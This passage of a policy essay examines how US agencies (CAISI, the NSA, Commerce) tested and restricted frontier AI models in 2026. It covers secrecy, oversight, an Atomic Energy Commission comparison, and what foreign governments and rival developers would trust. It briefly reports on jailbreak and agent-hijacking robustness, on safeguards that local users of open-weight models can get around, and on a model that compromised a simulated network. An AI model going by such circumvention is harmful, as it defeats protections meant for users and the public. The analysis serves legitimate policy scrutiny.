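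An NSA evaluator could adopt many of the same rules, such as reporting every flaw in widely used software immediately, barring its testers from moving to hacking units for a year, and deleting its copy of the model when the test ended. With these rules, it might protect developers better than a civilian body that runs its tests on NSA computers with NSA staff. But the people most worried about misuse could not tell whether the agency was following the rules.

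## Can outsiders check and trust the results?

Outsiders can check an evaluator only through what it publishes, and CAISI published little even before the White House intervened in June 2026. In late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart reported on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its later reports on individual models were mainly about Chinese ones. Two covered DeepSeek's models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered what was then China's most capable model. By May 2026 CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations, most of which it had never published.

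### The publication halt

Within a week of the signing of Executive Order 14409, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised it. The Journal linked the pause to a growing fear that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between offices may also have contributed.

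The fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold some outputs of an evaluation, such as an elicitation method or an unpatched flaw, but a poor reason to withhold a score. CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gave benchmark results and a statistical method, and neither would help anyone break into a network. Officials designing a secret benchmark might have wanted a few weeks to decide which results were sensitive. That would explain a short pause, but the agencies finished the testing framework in early August, and the reports on American models have not resumed.

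CAISI still published assessments of Chinese models. In July it released NIST's 21-page *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3. The halt seems either to have covered only American models or to have loosened for Chinese ones. NIST has also issued guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing.

The public therefore has official assessments of the models for which it needs them least. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, so any laboratory with enough computing power can rerun the tests and dispute CAISI's results. Outsiders can't do this with an unreleased American model. The GLM-5.2 report also contains a finding in the Chinese developer's favour, which is some evidence that CAISI wasn't simply promoting American companies. NIST (2026) said that the model appeared potentially more robust than other Chinese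 open-weight models against jailbreaks and attacks that hijack an AI agent, but warned that anyone running the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

### Who CAISI's staff answer to

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly during 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was director for four days before the administration pushed him out, according to Axios. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

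The Associated Press reported that month, in the story carried by ABC News, that officials at the unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. If Cairncross also accepted the Commerce Secretary's reported invitation to co-manage the unit, one of the people who stopped CAISI's reports now helps direct its testers.

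Because the arrangement is informal, no published order tells Congress and the developers who can instruct CAISI and on what subjects. Without one, a reader of a future CAISI report can't know whether the White House asked for changes to it. Defenders of the move told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, given its small budget, but more money wouldn't make CAISI's work easier to check unless it also published more.

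### A benchmark that developers can't contest

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote that the NSA decides which models are covered through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest", Breaking Defense reported. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. This makes the problem worse, because a company that disputes a decision has no second official to turn to.

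Some errors are unavoidable even if the NSA tests competently. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a model counts as covered if it solves 50. A model that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run has about an 18% chance of reaching 50 by luck. A developer that knew its score and the number of tasks could point out that the result was within the margin of error and ask for another run. But officials need not tell the developer its score, so it may not know that the result was close.

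Safety researchers worry more about the opposite error, in which weak elicitation leads the NSA to rate a dangerous model as harmless. The developer then has no reason to appeal. Only a third party would want to find the mistake, and third parties can't see the test. An appeal process for companies would therefore correct only errors that cost companies money. This is the main reason to want an assessor who works for neither side, such as the federally funded research centres that Liu proposes.

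Defenders of secrecy reply that a published test guides attackers and that models soon overfit to it. Car safety provides an example of overfitting. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, added a crash test that struck the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. When the institute struck the front corner on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings in 2016, only one did well enough for the same rating.

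But the institute could discover the problem because anyone can buy a car and crash it. The example supports keeping some tests unpublished and letting someone other than the original tester run them, but not having one secret test and one judge.

CAISI and UK AISI published a good deal about their Kimi K3 test without giving away the simulated network. According to NIST (2026), the model took over The Last Ones, the small company network, in 1 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The most capable closed models had succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. The report also explained that the network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate route for attackers.

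A critic can use this information to question the result without seeing the network itself. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence, so the result is good evidence that Kimi K3 can carry out the attack but poor evidence of how often it would succeed. The critic can also object that a determined criminal would use more than 100 million tokens, or that real defenders would have noticed the intrusion.

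A secret benchmark could become easier to check in similar ways. The NSA could publish the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each task, a short code that changes if anyone alters the task. When it later retired the tasks, it could release those that were safe to release, and outsiders could recompute their codes to confirm that the NSA had used them. Separate codes would make this possible even if other tasks had to stay secret. The codes would not prove that the test was good, but they would stop an agency from changing it to suit a verdict. A developer with cleared staff could also check the logs of its own model's attempts for scoring mistakes.

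Few of these details are currently available, even to the companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the August framework does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The National Cyber Director's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

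### From testing to control

Secret results matter more when the government acts on them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that had been on the market for only a few days. Anthropic then disabled both for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

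Private talks brought the models back. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke several times that weekend with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and with Cairncross. He also went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. Two weeks after the ban, Lutnick wrote that this work had "yielded significant progress" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Mythos 5 returned first, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government does not appear to have published the finding behind the ban or the standard the models had to meet before it lifted the restrictions.

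OpenAI accepted limits without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The company said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". It got the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. But according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI may have cooperated willingly at first and then found it harder to refuse.

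Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. On paper the official is right, since the order creates no licence. The Brennan Center points out that nobody knows what would happen if the 30-day review ended with the tests unfinished or the government and the developer still in disagreement. The developer could apparently release the model, but what happened to Anthropic might deter it.

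VandeHei likened the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models he said the administration had rejected or pulled back, so his count may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which were already publicly known. If it doesn't, the government has blocked models whose existence is not public, and outsiders cannot ask whether the evidence justified those decisions. The companies could speak up, but they depend on the same officials for their next release.

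Putting testing in a civilian agency would not have prevented most of this. Civilian officials took every step that reporters have traced to a particular office, and CAISI's parent department imposed the export controls. Only VandeHei's account describes the NSA's part.

The law that Commerce used made its decision hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to sue an agency. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would struggle to challenge a decision only on the grounds that the evidence was weak. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to attach conditions to any such power, including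 mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

Where testing sits still affects how long results stay secret. If officials tell CAISI to stop publishing, their successors can quickly reverse that political decision. Senators can ask about it, as Ted Budd did, and former staff can describe unclassified work to a reporter without committing a crime. Once results are classified, people who disclose them can go to prison, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold them. Supporters of civilian testing can fairly say that it is easier to fix, even if it failed in 2026.

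### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once tried to fix a similar conflict by splitting an agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress created the AEC in 1946 as a civilian body to take over atomic energy from the Army, which had run the project to build the bomb. After a 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies, the AEC had to both encourage the industry and regulate its safety, while still making the country's nuclear weapons. Civilian control had settled the argument with the military, but it left one agency judging a technology it wanted to succeed.

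The conflict affected what the AEC published. In 1957 it released an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the estimate for larger reactors in 1964 and 1965, and the figure rose to as many as 45,000. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when it released the papers under threat of a lawsuit. Meanwhile, in public hearings on emergency cooling systems, critics of the industry questioned the AEC's own experts, some of whom admitted doubts about whether the systems would work.

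Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and weapons. Unlike the AEC's commissioners, the NRC's did not have to promote the reactors they licensed, and delaying a reactor did not set back their own agency's programme.

The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a commission appointed by President Carter found that some of the AEC's old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC. Although the NRC is an independent agency, President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

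The weapons plants had almost no outside regulation. The agency that ran them also oversaw them, behind secrecy rules, and contamination built up for decades at sites such as Hanford in Washington State. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the plants that could make recommendations but not issue orders. In 1989 FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made parts for nuclear bombs, to investigate environmental crimes.

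For AI, the closest equivalent of the 1974 split would be to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and give it its own statute. That would remove one conflict of interest, but the NSA would still check its own work in secret, much as the agency running the weapons plants did after the split. The AEC's history also suggests that outsiders' legal rights matter as much as how agencies are organised. The public learned about the accident estimate and the doubtful cooling systems before the AEC was split, because outsiders had a legal right to request documents and question witnesses at hearings. Developers and the public have no such hearings for AI tests, whichever agency runs them.

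The comparison is weaker on timing. The NRC could take years over a reactor licence because the design hardly changed in the meantime. An AI developer would usually replace its model before even a six-month hearing ended. A right to challenge an AI test would have to produce a decision within weeks, or apply to the test method rather than to each model.

### What other governments would accept

A government with its own testers would rather test a model itself than rely on someone else's results. Britain can do this only while American developers supply the models. In September 2026 the US National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems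 first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

So Britain briefly had to rely on American tests that it could not repeat. The June export controls had already surprised the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. In both cases the White House or the Commerce Department made the decision, so moving American testing to another agency would not have restored the British institute's access to the models.

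The NSA could show cleared officials from the other Five Eyes countries the tasks and logs behind a finding, because their intelligence services already exchange secrets with it. A government outside that group, such as Brazil's or India's, would get only the conclusion and would have to wonder why an eavesdropping agency was recommending a particular model. It would therefore have little reason to trust an NSA statement that a model is safe. It would be more likely to believe a warning that hurt American interests, because the NSA would have little reason to invent one.

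The same reasoning applies to CAISI, whose parent department benefits from reports that Chinese models are insecure. Foreign readers would have less reason to doubt a report of a serious weakness in an American model, but those reports have stopped. Publishing both kinds of report would do more for CAISI's credibility abroad than any statement about its independence.

Joint testing makes results somewhat easier for outsiders to trust. When UK AISI puts its name to the Kimi K3 assessment, a third country knows that two governments' testers agreed on the result, though Beijing would probably still regard it as the verdict of two allies. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a test that Chinese scientists could run themselves on the same downloadable weights. Outsiders cannot check closed models this way, so a government that wants more than an assurance would need supervised access, in which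 its testers run their own tasks on the developer's or the host agency's computers.

### What rival developers would accept

A developer cares less about its model's score than about whether its competitors face the same test. If OpenAI's model waits four weeks and Google's waits three days, OpenAI wants to know that differences between the models explain the gap. In June, while its own release was on hold, OpenAI could not see Anthropic's talks with the White House, so it could not tell what had satisfied the officials. Companies that the administration didn't invite to the August meeting about the framework knew even less.

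CAISI could meet much of this concern by publishing its criteria and how long each review takes, and by giving every developer the logs for its own model. Reporting to the White House weakens this assurance, because companies could suspect that political ties had shortened a rival's review. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Published criteria would not stop a president from doing this, but they would let the losing company show that the decision broke the rules.

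The NSA can show rival developers less. It could give security clearances to a few employees at each large developer to let them see how it tests their models, which would be easy for companies that already hold classified contracts. But a start-up with no cleared staff would have to accept the label without seeing the evidence. The NSA is also a customer of some of the developers it would judge. A company that has refused to sell to the Pentagon might reasonably ask whether a competitor with a large contract gets a gentler test.

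Rival developers also need to know that the tester won't pass on what it learns about their models. According to Axios, the August framework calls for developers' models to stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them. If a developer or an outside inspector had the right to read those logs, they could settle a dispute over a leak or an unauthorised use, whether the tester was civilian or military.
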